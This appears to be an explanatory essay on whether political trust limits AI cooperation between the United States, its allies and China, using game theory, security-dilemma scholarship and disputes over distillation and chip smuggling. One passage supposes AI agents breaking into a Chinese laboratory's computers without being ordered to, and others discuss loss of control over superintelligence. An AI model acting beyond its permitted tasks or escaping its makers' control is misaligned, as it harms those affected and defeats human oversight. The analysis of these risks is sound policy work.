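# Political trust and AI cooperation between the United States, its Western allies and China

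## The claim about trust and what the word means between states

Political trust between states is one government's belief that another will honour its restraint rather than exploit it. Many officials and scholars think a shortage of this trust keeps the United States, its Western allies and China from working together on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Xiao Qian, the deputy head of a security research centre at Beijing's Tsinghua University, makes this argument in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026). In Xiao's view, Washington and Beijing already understand the risks, and the open question is whether each trusts the other to "act with relative restraint and responsibility".

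In support, Xiao points to worries that the two governments share: loss of control over AI in military use, misuse of generative models (systems that produce text, images or computer code), and weak points in critical infrastructure. Xiao argues that these worries have rarely led to practical cooperation because officials first ask whether a proposal helps the other side, but names no particular proposal that failed for that reason. The desire to lead in AI is a competing explanation. Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September 2026 to set up an alert system for AI incidents, but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report carried by ChinaTechNews. A government that wants the lead more than mutual restraint might reject a limit even if it trusted the other side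 completely.

The United States and China are the central parties because their companies build most frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Western allies are mainly Britain, Canada, Australia and the NATO members of continental Europe. In nearly all these countries, private companies build most of the AI models, so a government's promise about frontier AI is usually a promise about firms it does not own.

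It is less clear how much trust the claim requires. Chinese diplomats speak of "strategic mutual trust", meaning broad confidence between governments in each other's long-term intentions, and Xiao calls it unrealistic to expect this in AI. A much weaker requirement is minimum trust, the lowest level of belief at which a state will risk a given kind of cooperation. Two of Xiao's essays differ on whether cooperation can produce even that. *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* presents limited cooperation as a way to make miscalculation less likely, and expressly not as a way to establish trust. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao expects small practical steps to rebuild "a minimal level of trust" over time, enough to manage risks while the political differences remain.

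### Four depths of cooperation

Different forms of AI cooperation expose a government to very different losses. It helps to separate four levels, from shallowest to deepest: exchanging warnings, comparing terms and test methods, conducting joint research or testing, and agreeing to limits on development or use.

When governments exchange warnings, one tells another about a serious AI accident or misuse. The sender admits that something went wrong, and may reveal where. The receiver has to decide whether to believe the message, and shows restraint by not using it for an attack or for propaganda. Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for such warnings in September 2026, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of it.

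Comparing terms and test methods goes a little further. Officials and scientists explain what they mean by words such as "incident" or "loss of control", and how they check a model for dangerous abilities. Even the September announcements used different terms. The White House wrote of "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's official term for advanced AI, while the Chinese State Council wrote of AI. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reports that in November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sharing a test method can reveal sensitive knowledge, because designing a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon requires knowing something about how to make one.

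In joint research or testing, teams from both countries work on the same technical problem or examine the same model. Each side exposes its people and equipment and gives the other access, and a partner may learn things that make its own models stronger. The "joint or parallel scenario exercises" that Xiao proposes are a form of this work with little exposure, because participants can rehearse an accident without giving anyone access to a model.

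Agreed limits require each government to give up something it could otherwise do, such as allowing companies to train models beyond a certain capability or handing particular military decisions to software. If one side keeps the limit and the other secretly breaks it, the side that kept it falls behind. The four are therefore ordered roughly by how exposed they leave a government, but exceptions are easy to find. For example, a ban on something neither military wants to do exposes a government less than a joint project on the most dangerous abilities of current models.

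### How scholars define trust between states

In *Going global*, Ruzicka and Keating (2015) divide research on trust between states into rationalist, social and psychological strands. They also warn that international relations are structured differently from the domestic and personal relations that most other trust research has focused on. Haukkala, van de Wetering and Vuorelma (2018) adopt the same three strands in *Trust in International Relations*.

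Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) belongs to the rationalist strand. Kydd treats trust as one state's belief that another would rather return cooperation than take advantage of it. A state that itself wants to cooperate will do so once it thinks this is likely enough, and Kydd reserves the word "trust" for estimates above that threshold. The threshold depends on the stakes. Tuomas Forsberg, who wrote the closing chapter of the volume by Haukkala and colleagues, sums up the rationalist position as one in which distrust prevails where the possible losses outweigh the gains. To take invented figures, a government might act on a warning if it thought there was one chance in three that the sender was honest, because checking takes little effort. The same government might refuse a limit on its best models even at nine chances in ten, if it feared that a single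 secret breach would make it lose a decisive lead. Kydd also argues that a state can raise another's estimate by taking risks that an exploiter would avoid.

Aaron Hoffman's 2002 "fiduciary approach", as Haukkala and colleagues describe it, treats trust as the expectation that others will "do what is right", and holds that trusting others places an obligation on them. It differs from Kydd's account when circumstances change. Suppose that two governments agree to hold back a certain kind of AI training, and a year later one of them finds an easy way to profit from breaking the agreement. On Kydd's account, the other government should revise its estimate, since its partner's preferences may have changed. On Hoffman's, it would still expect its partner to keep the promise, and would regard a breach as a wrong. That may be a reasonable expectation between old allies, but Washington and Beijing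 would have to expect a good deal more of each other than Kydd's account requires.

Rathbun's *Trust in International Cooperation* uses social psychology to study the people who make decisions. Individuals in the same circumstances differ markedly in how ready they are to cooperate, because they differ in how trustworthy they believe others are. Trust in a particular partner depends on evidence about that partner in a given situation, whereas general trust is a disposition a person has before seeing any such evidence. According to Haukkala and colleagues' account of Rathbun's view, people with general trust are more optimistic that others will keep their agreements and more eager to commit to binding treaties. An election can therefore change a government's willingness to sign an AI agreement even if the other side has done nothing new. The disposition probably matters less between the United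 States and China than between strangers, since officials in each capital already hold strong opinions about the other.

Despite these disputes, Forsberg finds that the literature shares a core idea of trust as a belief, held under uncertainty, that the other party does what it should and at least does not intend to cheat or cause harm. Political trust, meaning one government's belief that another will honour restraint rather than exploit it, is a version of this idea. This definition is closest to Kydd's and does not specify why the other government holds back.

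Some recent work questions whether trust should be studied as a belief. In *From trust to trusting*, Wille (2025) follows scholars who treat trust as something people do in their dealings with one another, and offers three ways to study it, as a product of practices, as a background to them, or as a practice itself. An incident channel can illustrate all three. Officials who exchange messages every month may come to believe one another, which makes trust a product of the routine. They may also read each message without asking again why the other side sent it, so that trust is a background to the exchange. Or one could say that an official who passes on an embarrassing accident report is trusting the other side by doing so, whatever the official privately believes.

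Wille, Simon and colleagues (2026) go further in *New Perspectives on Trust in International Conflicts*, suggesting that trust can grow inside a conflict. Rivals have to make high-stakes decisions, learn about each other's interests as they do so, and may form bonds by coming through the conflict safely. This proposal challenges the older view that conflict only erodes trust. Much would still have to be shown in any given case, but the proposal does mean that rivalry over AI is not by itself proof that trust is impossible.

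Forsberg concedes that it is not always clear how collectives such as states can trust each other, except as sums of individuals. He answers that people who represent a state think and act on its behalf, and that bureaucracies can develop dispositions of their own. For an AI agreement, this suggests that one government trusts another when the officials whose consent matters are willing to act on the belief that the other is trustworthy. Officials in a finance ministry may be willing to do so long before those in an intelligence service.

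### Trust and the things people confuse with it

Several other conditions can hold an agreement together, and diplomats often call them all trust. The one closest to trust is reliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus some further element, though they disagree about what that element is. Annette Baier argued that someone who relies on an alarm clock feels disappointed when it breaks, but only someone who trusted can feel betrayed. The entry adds that, beyond some point, monitoring and constraining people more means trusting them less. A government that accepts a limit on AI only because its own inspectors can see every relevant computer is mostly relying on the inspectors.

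A government is predictable when others know what it will do, whether or not they welcome it. A particular threat or promise is credible when others believe the government will carry it out. Neither predictability nor credibility requires trust. Nuclear deterrence depends on credible threats between governments that may barely trust each other, and in Kydd's account, a state that cooperates only because it fears punishment gives others no reason to trust it.

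Shared interest is harder to separate from trust. Two governments may both want to prevent an AI-assisted epidemic, yet each may suspect the other of using joint safety work to collect secrets. Russell Hardin linked interest and trust through the idea of "encapsulated interests," in which the trustworthy party takes the other's interests as its own because it wants the relationship to last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this describes only reliability. Its example is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. They can rely on him to treat them well, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why he did it. An AI parallel would be a government that attends every joint test to learn how far its rival has got, and stops cooperating once it has learned enough.

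Baier's answer is that trustworthy people act out of goodwill. Critics reply that we trust strangers without presuming goodwill, and this seems right for governments. No one expects the Chinese Communist Party and the United States to wish each other well. Political trust, in the sense used for AI agreements, requires only that the other government will hold back where it could take advantage. A strict follower of Baier would call much of this well-founded reliance rather than trust. That is a fair objection to the word, but governments would still have to find out the same things about each other.

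Friendship between leaders is the least dependable substitute. In 2018 Trump told a rally that he and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, had fallen in love. Their summit in Hanoi the following year ended without an agreement on nuclear weapons. Warm relations can lead to meetings and may help each leader judge the other's sincerity, but a defence ministry can't use them to find out what the other country's laboratories are doing.

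### Intentions, control and successors

Hardin also observed that trust usually has three parts: one party trusts another to do a particular thing. The question of whether Washington trusts Beijing is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what Beijing is trusted to do. Forsberg makes the same point about NATO, whose European members may have trusted the United States on security but not necessarily on environmental policy. For AI agreements, even the particular thing must be broken down further, because a promise can fail at three points.

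A government's intentions are the most familiar of these, and the only one Kydd's definition covers. They concern whether the people in power want the agreement to work or hope to gain from the other side's restraint.

A government's ability to control its own companies and armed forces is separate from its intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists competence alongside willingness as a condition of trust, and notes that we do not trust people to do what we think they lack the skill for. In AI, competence includes the power to find out what a laboratory is training, to stop the training, and to keep military units from using a system in forbidden ways. Evidence of good intentions does little to establish this competence. A law that obliges companies to report accidents, or a record of officials enforcing one, would be better evidence.

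Trust between states also depends on whether a leader's successors will keep the leader's promises. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, under a deal that Barack Obama's government had negotiated. Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018. An Iranian official could have judged Obama's intentions and his ability to deliver correctly and still have been wrong about what the United States would do. In China, Xi Jinping has led the Communist Party since 2012, so foreign governments have little evidence of which promises the next leader will keep. A change of government does the least damage to an exchange of warnings, because each warning is useful when it arrives, and the most to a limit on AI development, because the side that held back may not be able to recover the lost time.

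### A sincere government without control, and a hostile one that is predictable

A government could agree in good faith that none of its laboratories will train a model beyond a set capability until outside experts have tested the previous one. But if no law requires the laboratories to report what they train, and the government has few staff who could inspect them, a company could exceed the limit without telling anyone.

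When the other country's intelligence service finds out, it sees a breach but cannot easily tell whether the government failed or lied. Xiao describes a similar confusion over AI accidents, in which a malfunction looks like an attack and, where trust is low, "a failure may be perceived as intent". This government would be trustworthy under Kydd's definition because it prefers to return cooperation, but that preference is not enough to uphold an agreed limit. More summits and friendlier statements would not help, because the problem lies in its domestic law and its shortage of inspectors.

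Shallower forms of cooperation hold up better when a sincere government has little control over its companies. It can still compare test methods, which needs only its own scientists. It can also send honest warnings, but only about what its laboratories tell it. Joint testing depends on whether a company agrees to open its models. Because a dishonest government can also plead weakness, a partner may reasonably ask for proof of control before giving any credit for sincerity, and a government that really is weak will struggle to provide it.

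The reverse case would be a government that fully controls its laboratories and exploits any restraint by others whenever it benefits from doing so. Because it always behaves this way and everyone knows it, other governments can predict it perfectly but should not trust it at all.

Some cooperation with a hostile government remains possible. If one of its AI systems accidentally causes damage abroad, the government has good reason to warn its rivals quickly, since they might otherwise retaliate for what looks like an attack. Rivals can rely on that warning without assuming goodwill. But the same government would send a false warning if it thought this would frighten a rival into shutting down a useful system, so the receiver has to consider each time what the sender stands to gain. In an exchange of test methods, the government would share only what it could give away without hurting itself,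 and it would study whatever it received.

When states are negotiating agreed limits, a hostile government's predictability makes cooperation harder unless something else changes its incentives, because its rivals know it will cheat as soon as it benefits from doing so. They could still sign if they were able to detect a breach early and respond harshly enough to deter one. They would then be relying on their own monitoring and threats, and would not need to believe that the hostile government would restrain itself.

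## How distrust defeats an agreement that both sides want

An AI agreement can fail even when neither government is hostile. Both may prefer mutual restraint to a race and intend to keep their word, yet neither holds back because each fears that the other won't. In the study of international relations, the security dilemma explains why one country's precautions frighten another, and a simple game shows how much trust each side needs before it will risk holding back.

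### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). States have no authority above them, so each worries that another may attack or dominate it. A state therefore acquires power to protect itself, even if neither it nor its neighbours want a war or an empire. This makes the neighbours less secure and, as Herz put it, "compels them to prepare for the worst", which gives the first state new reason to worry.

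A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. It does most harm between two security-seeking states, which prefer mutual restraint to exploiting a rival's restraint. A greedy state prefers to exploit that restraint, so a neighbour that arms against it is not making a mistake.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses the British navy before the First World War as an example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a large navy, British ministers saw it as a threat, and they often overlooked that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to British ships. Jervis thinks this kind of oversight makes the security dilemma much worse. Leaders who know their own arms are defensive tend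 to assume that the rival knows it too, so they treat any objection as proof of bad intentions. In 1949, for example, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, suggested to the Senate that only a guilty country would feel threatened by the treaty that founded NATO.

In Jervis's account, two conditions sharpen the dilemma. One is that offensive and defensive means look alike. Forts can't be used to invade, so a state that builds only forts reassures its neighbours, and they get a warning if it later starts to buy tanks. If the same equipment serves for both attack and defence, a peaceful state can't arm itself without looking like an aggressor.

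The other condition is that attack has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy an opponent's forces and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis separates two questions about this advantage. The first is whether a dollar spent on defence can offset a dollar spent on attack, which mainly affects arms races. The second is whether a state gains by striking first with the forces it already has, which mainly affects how a crisis ends.

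When both conditions hold, peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to attack first. Jervis found no period that fits this description exactly, but thought that Europe before 1914 came close. Commanders there believed that a quick offensive would win the war. They were soon proved wrong by trenches and machine guns, but by then their belief had already done harm. Governments' beliefs about the balance between attack and defence can therefore matter as much as the balance itself.

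### Whether AI meets the two conditions

Much of AI meets the first condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools that detect weaknesses in software, which defenders use to find and repair flaws in their own systems and attackers can use to find flaws in someone else's. A general-purpose model is even harder to classify, because its owner can use the same model for medical research one day and a military task the next.

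It is less clear that AI favours attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI's effect on the balance between offence and defence as sometimes unpredictable, and cites one study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. For cyberattacks, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) expresses doubt that a single balance can be usefully defined. The term "offence-defence balance" can refer to how often states attack, how much damage they do, how easily they can coerce others, or how much effort an attack takes. AI could make break-ins easier and recovery faster, so two defence ministries with the same facts could disagree about whether attackers or defenders had gained.

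The greater fear is that one side will gain a sudden lead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite analysts who think a far more capable AI might locate an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would remove the threat of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other. The political scientist James Fearon replies that the other side could take countermeasures that even a superhuman system would struggle to overcome, and other sceptics expect spies to steal the technology before any lead can last. Rendall and colleagues respond that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

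They also point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as one counts planes or missiles, and that the available tests are imprecise. In a crisis, this could lead both sides to believe that they would win, and in peacetime, that they are falling behind. The evidence suggests that most general-purpose AI systems meet the first condition, while the second is unproven but plausible enough to frighten a cautious government.

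### A one-round game of restraint

Jervis borrowed a story from Rousseau to show how fear alone can defeat cooperation. Several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter would rather share the stag than eat a rabbit, but a hunter who expects another to leave will go after a rabbit too. Each side wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and some authors call it a trust dilemma.

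In a simple model of an AI agreement, two governments each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back on a dangerous line of development or to race. One government's payoffs are as follows.

| | The rival restrains itself | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The government restrains itself** | 1 | −k |
| **The government races** | t | 0 |

Payoffs are measured on an arbitrary scale where mutual racing is worth 0 and mutual restraint is worth 1. On this scale, k is what a government loses by holding back while its rival races, and t is what it gets by racing while its rival holds back. The value of t is less than 1 for a security-seeking government, which prefers mutual restraint to a one-sided win, and more than 1 for a greedy one.

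Let p be the government's estimate of the probability that its rival is security-seeking, and assume for now that a security-seeking rival will hold back and a greedy one will race. If the government restrains itself, it gets 1 with probability p and loses k with probability 1 − p, so its expected payoff is p − (1 − p)k. If it races, it gets t with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is pt. Restraint is at least as good as racing when

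p − (1 − p)k ≥ pt.

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p(1 + k − t) ≥ k, and therefore

p ≥ k / (1 + k − t).

The right-hand side is the minimum trust that the agreement requires. If k is 4 and t is 0.5, for example, the threshold is 4 divided by 4.5, or about 0.89. A government that is 85 per cent sure its rival is security-seeking would expect 0.25 from restraint and 0.425 from racing, so it would race. If both governments are security-seeking but each is only 85 per cent sure of the other, both race and get 0, when mutual restraint would have given each of them 1.

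The result depends heavily on k. Jervis thought the fear of losing by cooperating alone was the strongest force behind the security dilemma. He compared it to the hunger of a hunter who will starve without a meal today, and who may take the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait behind the Channel until an aggressor had revealed itself, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not. In AI, a country that could catch up within months of discovering a breach would be in Britain's position. If k falls from 4 to 0.5 and t stays the same, the threshold drops from 0.89 to 0.5. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gave peaceful players payoffs that match those lower figures in a laboratory test of Kydd's theory. Inspection could also lower k by exposing a breach before it had done much harm.

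Yoder and Haynes contrast this reasoning with offensive realism, a school whose members argue that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and must act as if the worst were true. In the game, that means treating p as 0, and a government that does so will refuse any restraint that could leave it worse off. The formula doesn't support this rule, because restraint is the better choice when p is high enough. But the rule and the formula differ less in practice as the stakes rise. If k were 99 and t were 0.5, a government would need to be about 99.5 per cent sure, and officials are rarely that sure of what a rival will do.

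### Trusting a rival that does not trust you

The calculation so far has assumed that a security-seeking rival will hold back. But that rival faces the same choice, and if it is not confident enough that the first government will hold back, it will race to protect itself.

The first government's decision therefore depends on the chance that the rival will actually hold back. This is p multiplied by r, the chance that a security-seeking rival trusts the first government enough to take the risk. Suppose that Washington puts p at 0.95 but r at only 0.8. The product is 0.76, below the 0.89 required in the example, so Washington races even though it is almost sure that Beijing is peaceful. Even if Washington were certain of this, it would still race unless r was at least 0.89.

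An official in this position gains little from more evidence that the rival is peaceful. Convincing the rival of one's own intentions would be more useful, but suspicion makes that harder. Jervis notes that when one hunter voices doubts about the others, they become more likely to expect him to leave, and so more likely to leave themselves. Sometimes officials do not consider that both sides might hold back. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended building one after comparing the results if Britain built, if Russia built and if both did, but it did not mention the possibility that neither would.

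When t exceeds 1, trust cannot make restraint the better choice in a single round. With k at 4 and t at 1.5, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.14, and no probability can be that high. If the rival holds back, racing brings 1.5 and restraint only 1. If the rival races, racing brings 0 and restraint brings -4. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does. When this is true for both governments, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to race although both would be better off if both held back.

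This bears on the competing explanation, that governments fail to cooperate because they want to lead. A government whose t is above 1 will not change its choice even if it becomes convinced that its rival is sincere. Only different payoffs would change its choice, for instance through penalties for a breach or the prospect of losing future cooperation. Reassurance is more likely to work on a government whose t is below 1 but whose p is too low. Its rival can win it over by taking risks that an exploiter would avoid. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) calls these costly signals. They work if trustworthy states are more willing than others to take risks for cooperation.

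### The argument that a race to superintelligence is a trap

The central disagreement about racing to superintelligence is whether the United States and China are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, which is narrower than what the White House means by "super intelligence". In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that it is an assurance game. They start from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race, and argue that these same assumptions make a race self-defeating.

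The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the country that built it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicts that those who have it will "wield complete dominance over those who don't". This would require a sudden leap in progress, because rivals could match gradual improvement or interfere in time. The new system would also have to defeat the nuclear forces that now protect weaker countries. The second assumption is that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

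War is the first danger that follows. If a finished American project would leave China defenceless, China has reason to sabotage or attack the project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which this might not happen, and find each unsatisfactory:

- China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing either, and the United States would have no need to hurry.
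- The United States might keep the project secret, but its data centres and use of electricity would be hard to hide.
- China might expect to win the race itself, but that would mean a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

Espionage does not solve the problem. If China can steal the results, the American lead disappears, and if China can't, it has a stronger motive to attack.

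Loss of control is another danger. Katzke and Futerman argue that the first assumption makes it both more likely and worse, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. If AI advanced fast enough to give one country a decisive lead over every other army, it would also advance faster than the methods for controlling it. A system able to defeat the world's armies could also defeat the army of the country that made it.

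The last danger is that a superintelligence that its builders did control would give a handful of people power over the rest of their own country. An American victory in the race might then destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that each government should prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, so t is below 1 and the only reason to race is the belief that the other side will. They add that governments need not be certain that their rival will hold back, because the confidence they need falls as the gap between the payoffs for mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. On the scale of the one-round game, k, t and the threshold all equal one ninth, so a government would hold back if it saw a better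 than one-in-nine chance that its rival would too.

Such a low threshold is hard to reconcile with their first assumption. In these figures, a government that holds back alone does only one point worse than in a mutual race, while it gains nine points from mutual restraint. Yet if superintelligence brings complete dominance, holding back alone could be about the worst thing that ever happens to a state. The figures, and the argument based on them, make sense only if a mutual race would be nearly as bad because it would probably end in war or loss of control.

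### What decides whether a lead is worth the risk

The usual objection to a pause is that the other side would not observe it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a claim about k, and Katzke and Futerman could accept it, because holding back alone is a mistake in an assurance game too. The more serious objection is that a decisive lead would be worth having even if China held back, which would mean that t is above 1.

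This claim depends on how likely a government thinks it is to lose control of what it builds, and how bad it thinks that would be. For a rough calculation, again with invented numbers, suppose that a safe one-sided win is worth 2, twice as much as mutual restraint, and that a government racing alone has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. If it counts loss of control as a loss of 8, t is 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 8, or 0.5, and the game is the assurance game of the earlier example. If it counts loss of control as a loss of only 2, t is 1.4, which is more than mutual restraint is worth, so no amount of trust will make it hold back. The same happens if it keeps the loss at 8 but puts the chance at 2 per cent, since t is then 1.8.

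A government can therefore behave like a greedy state without being more aggressive than its rival, if it thinks the technology is safer than its rival does. Two governments with identical ambitions could play different games because their scientists gave them different advice about how well the technology can be controlled.

Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which racing is rational even for a government that fears loss of control. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as disastrous as losing control itself, however the Chinese project turns out. It therefore builds. It would stop only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would hold back. If it put its own risk of losing control at 50 per cent, 50 per cent confidence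 in China would be enough. A government that fears the technology more therefore needs less trust in its rival to stop.

Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which a leader and a laggard each choose to pause or to race. They treat racing as carrying a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Four outcomes are possible, depending mainly on how large a loss the two governments see in an uncontrolled superintelligence:

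- If the loss is large enough, both pause whatever the other does, and trust is unnecessary.
- If it is small enough, both race, and trust is useless. This is most likely when the two are almost level, because a little haste could then decide the winner.
- In between, each will pause if it expects the other to, and the outcome depends on trust.
- If the two are far apart, the leader may pause out of caution while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

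The range in which governments pause grows when winning brings a smaller advantage, and also when governments are moderately unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence. Fearon's doubts about a decisive lead therefore matter in practice. A government that shares them has less to gain from racing alone and less to lose from holding back alone, so both t and k fall.

Roussel and colleagues think that there is little room for a moratorium now, but that the room is growing because experts and the public increasingly fear loss of control. Much of their evidence is open letters and opinion polls, which are a poor guide to how the few officials who would make the decision weigh the risk. Two of the seven authors also have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model is useful mainly for showing that trust affects the outcome only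 within a certain range of beliefs. Governments that are confident of controlling superintelligence and expect it to bring lasting dominance will race whether or not they trust each other.

### Reading intentions from software

Governments often judge each other's intentions by their weapons. Jervis gives an example from the Cold War, when both superpowers kept nuclear missiles on submarines. Those missiles were suited to retaliation but of little use against the other side's submarines. A country needed submarine-hunting equipment to take away its rival's ability to retaliate, so it could look peaceful by not developing any. General-purpose AI has no obvious counterpart to that equipment. The training that makes a model better at writing and repairing code also makes it better at breaking into computers, so a government cannot give up the threatening abilities and keep the rest.

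Katzke and Futerman accept that this makes arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed. They expect a superintelligence project to be different because it would need enormous data centres that other countries could see from outside. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with much less computing power. It may also be hard to tell what a visible data centre is for, because private companies now train the most capable models and sell them to ordinary customers. A satellite photograph would not show whether a company is training its next commercial product or a system meant to overpower a rival state.

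AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, add a further problem because they can do things that no one ordered. A distrustful government could mistake an agent's unplanned break-in for a deliberate one, which is the kind of error Xiao warns about.

Suppose a leading American AI company is testing how well its agents find weaknesses in software, and the agents break into a Chinese laboratory's computers without being told to. The laboratory's security staff would see coordinated intruders whose activity led back to the company, and they would have good reason to suspect a planned operation. The company would have the records that showed otherwise. American officials might not know what had happened either, and a quick denial from Washington could look like a lie.

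How the victim interprets such an event depends on what it believed beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that a peaceful rival's systems have a 5 per cent chance of causing a break-in by accident in a given year, and that a hostile rival has a 30 per cent chance of ordering one. By Bayes' rule, a government that was 95 per cent sure its rival was peaceful would be 76 per cent sure after a break-in. A government that began at 50 per cent would fall to about 14 per cent. The first government started above the threshold of 0.89 in the earlier example and ended below it, so a single accident would turn it from restraint to racing.

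The speed of AI-enabled systems makes the problem worse because, as Xiao observes, it leaves governments less time to assess an incident before they respond. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. Officials who suspect this have reason to doubt their own instruments as well as the other side's word. An explanation from the rival would help only if they believed it, and a government that had ordered an attack would have a strong reason to call it an accident.

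## What Washington and Beijing distrust in each other's AI policy

American and Chinese officials would approach an unexplained break-in with several years of complaints about each other's AI policy. Some complaints are about what the other government wants, some about whether it can control its companies, and some about whether its promises will last.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger AI model and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities independently.

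Just Security, a law and policy journal, traces the American complaint to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying their models on a large scale. The White House repeated the accusation in April, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

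In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused six companies, the three already named plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American models. The agencies say the companies evaded geographic restrictions by using resellers known as "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They also allege that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They describe distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy.

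The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek don't fit. The agencies list American models that they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Data from these two models may have gone into later versions, but it can't have been used to train the original R1. The discrepancy gives Beijing an easy reason to dismiss the document, though it doesn't disprove the copying, which American companies had reported themselves.

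The agencies believe that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker charge than that Beijing ordered them. If Beijing knew, the complaint is either about its intentions, because it chose not to act, or about its control, because it could not stop the companies. Either would worry an American negotiating a limit on AI training, because these same companies would have to comply with it.

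China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, sometimes on Chinese models. The American agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, so the two sides disagree mainly about how the Chinese companies got access. The ministry's reply is weak on this point, because Chinese companies offer many of their models openly to foreign businesses, and learning from those is different from using resellers to get round a ban. The spokesperson offered "constructive and professional discussions" with Washington, but promised countermeasures if it punished Chinese companies over distillation.

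### Smuggled chips, military research and cybersecurity

On 8 December 2026 the American Justice Department announced charges against Shuwei Sam Shao, a Chinese executive accused of diverting servers with Nvidia's AI chips to China. Shao allegedly acted on behalf of Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The group allegedly used front companies to hide the real buyers, and passed American inspections by displaying replica servers after shipping the real ones to China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that some customers had ties to the Chinese military, and that one of Shao's companies develops parts for missiles and radar.

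Prosecutors still have to prove these allegations. The other two defendants are an American and a Taiwanese citizen, and the case involves employees of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, so it raises doubts about control in both countries.

A related complaint concerns Beijing's willingness to arrange inspections that are within its power. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the American commerce department, announced a new policy in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). If a foreign government's inaction stops American officials from checking how a company uses American technology, the company goes on an "Unverified List" after 60 days. After another 60 days it can go on the Entity List, which restricts what it may buy.

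Beijing responds that the chip export controls are illegitimate. When Washington cited the risk of diversion through South-East Asia and Brazil in November 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused it of having "wantonly interfered with normal trade", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

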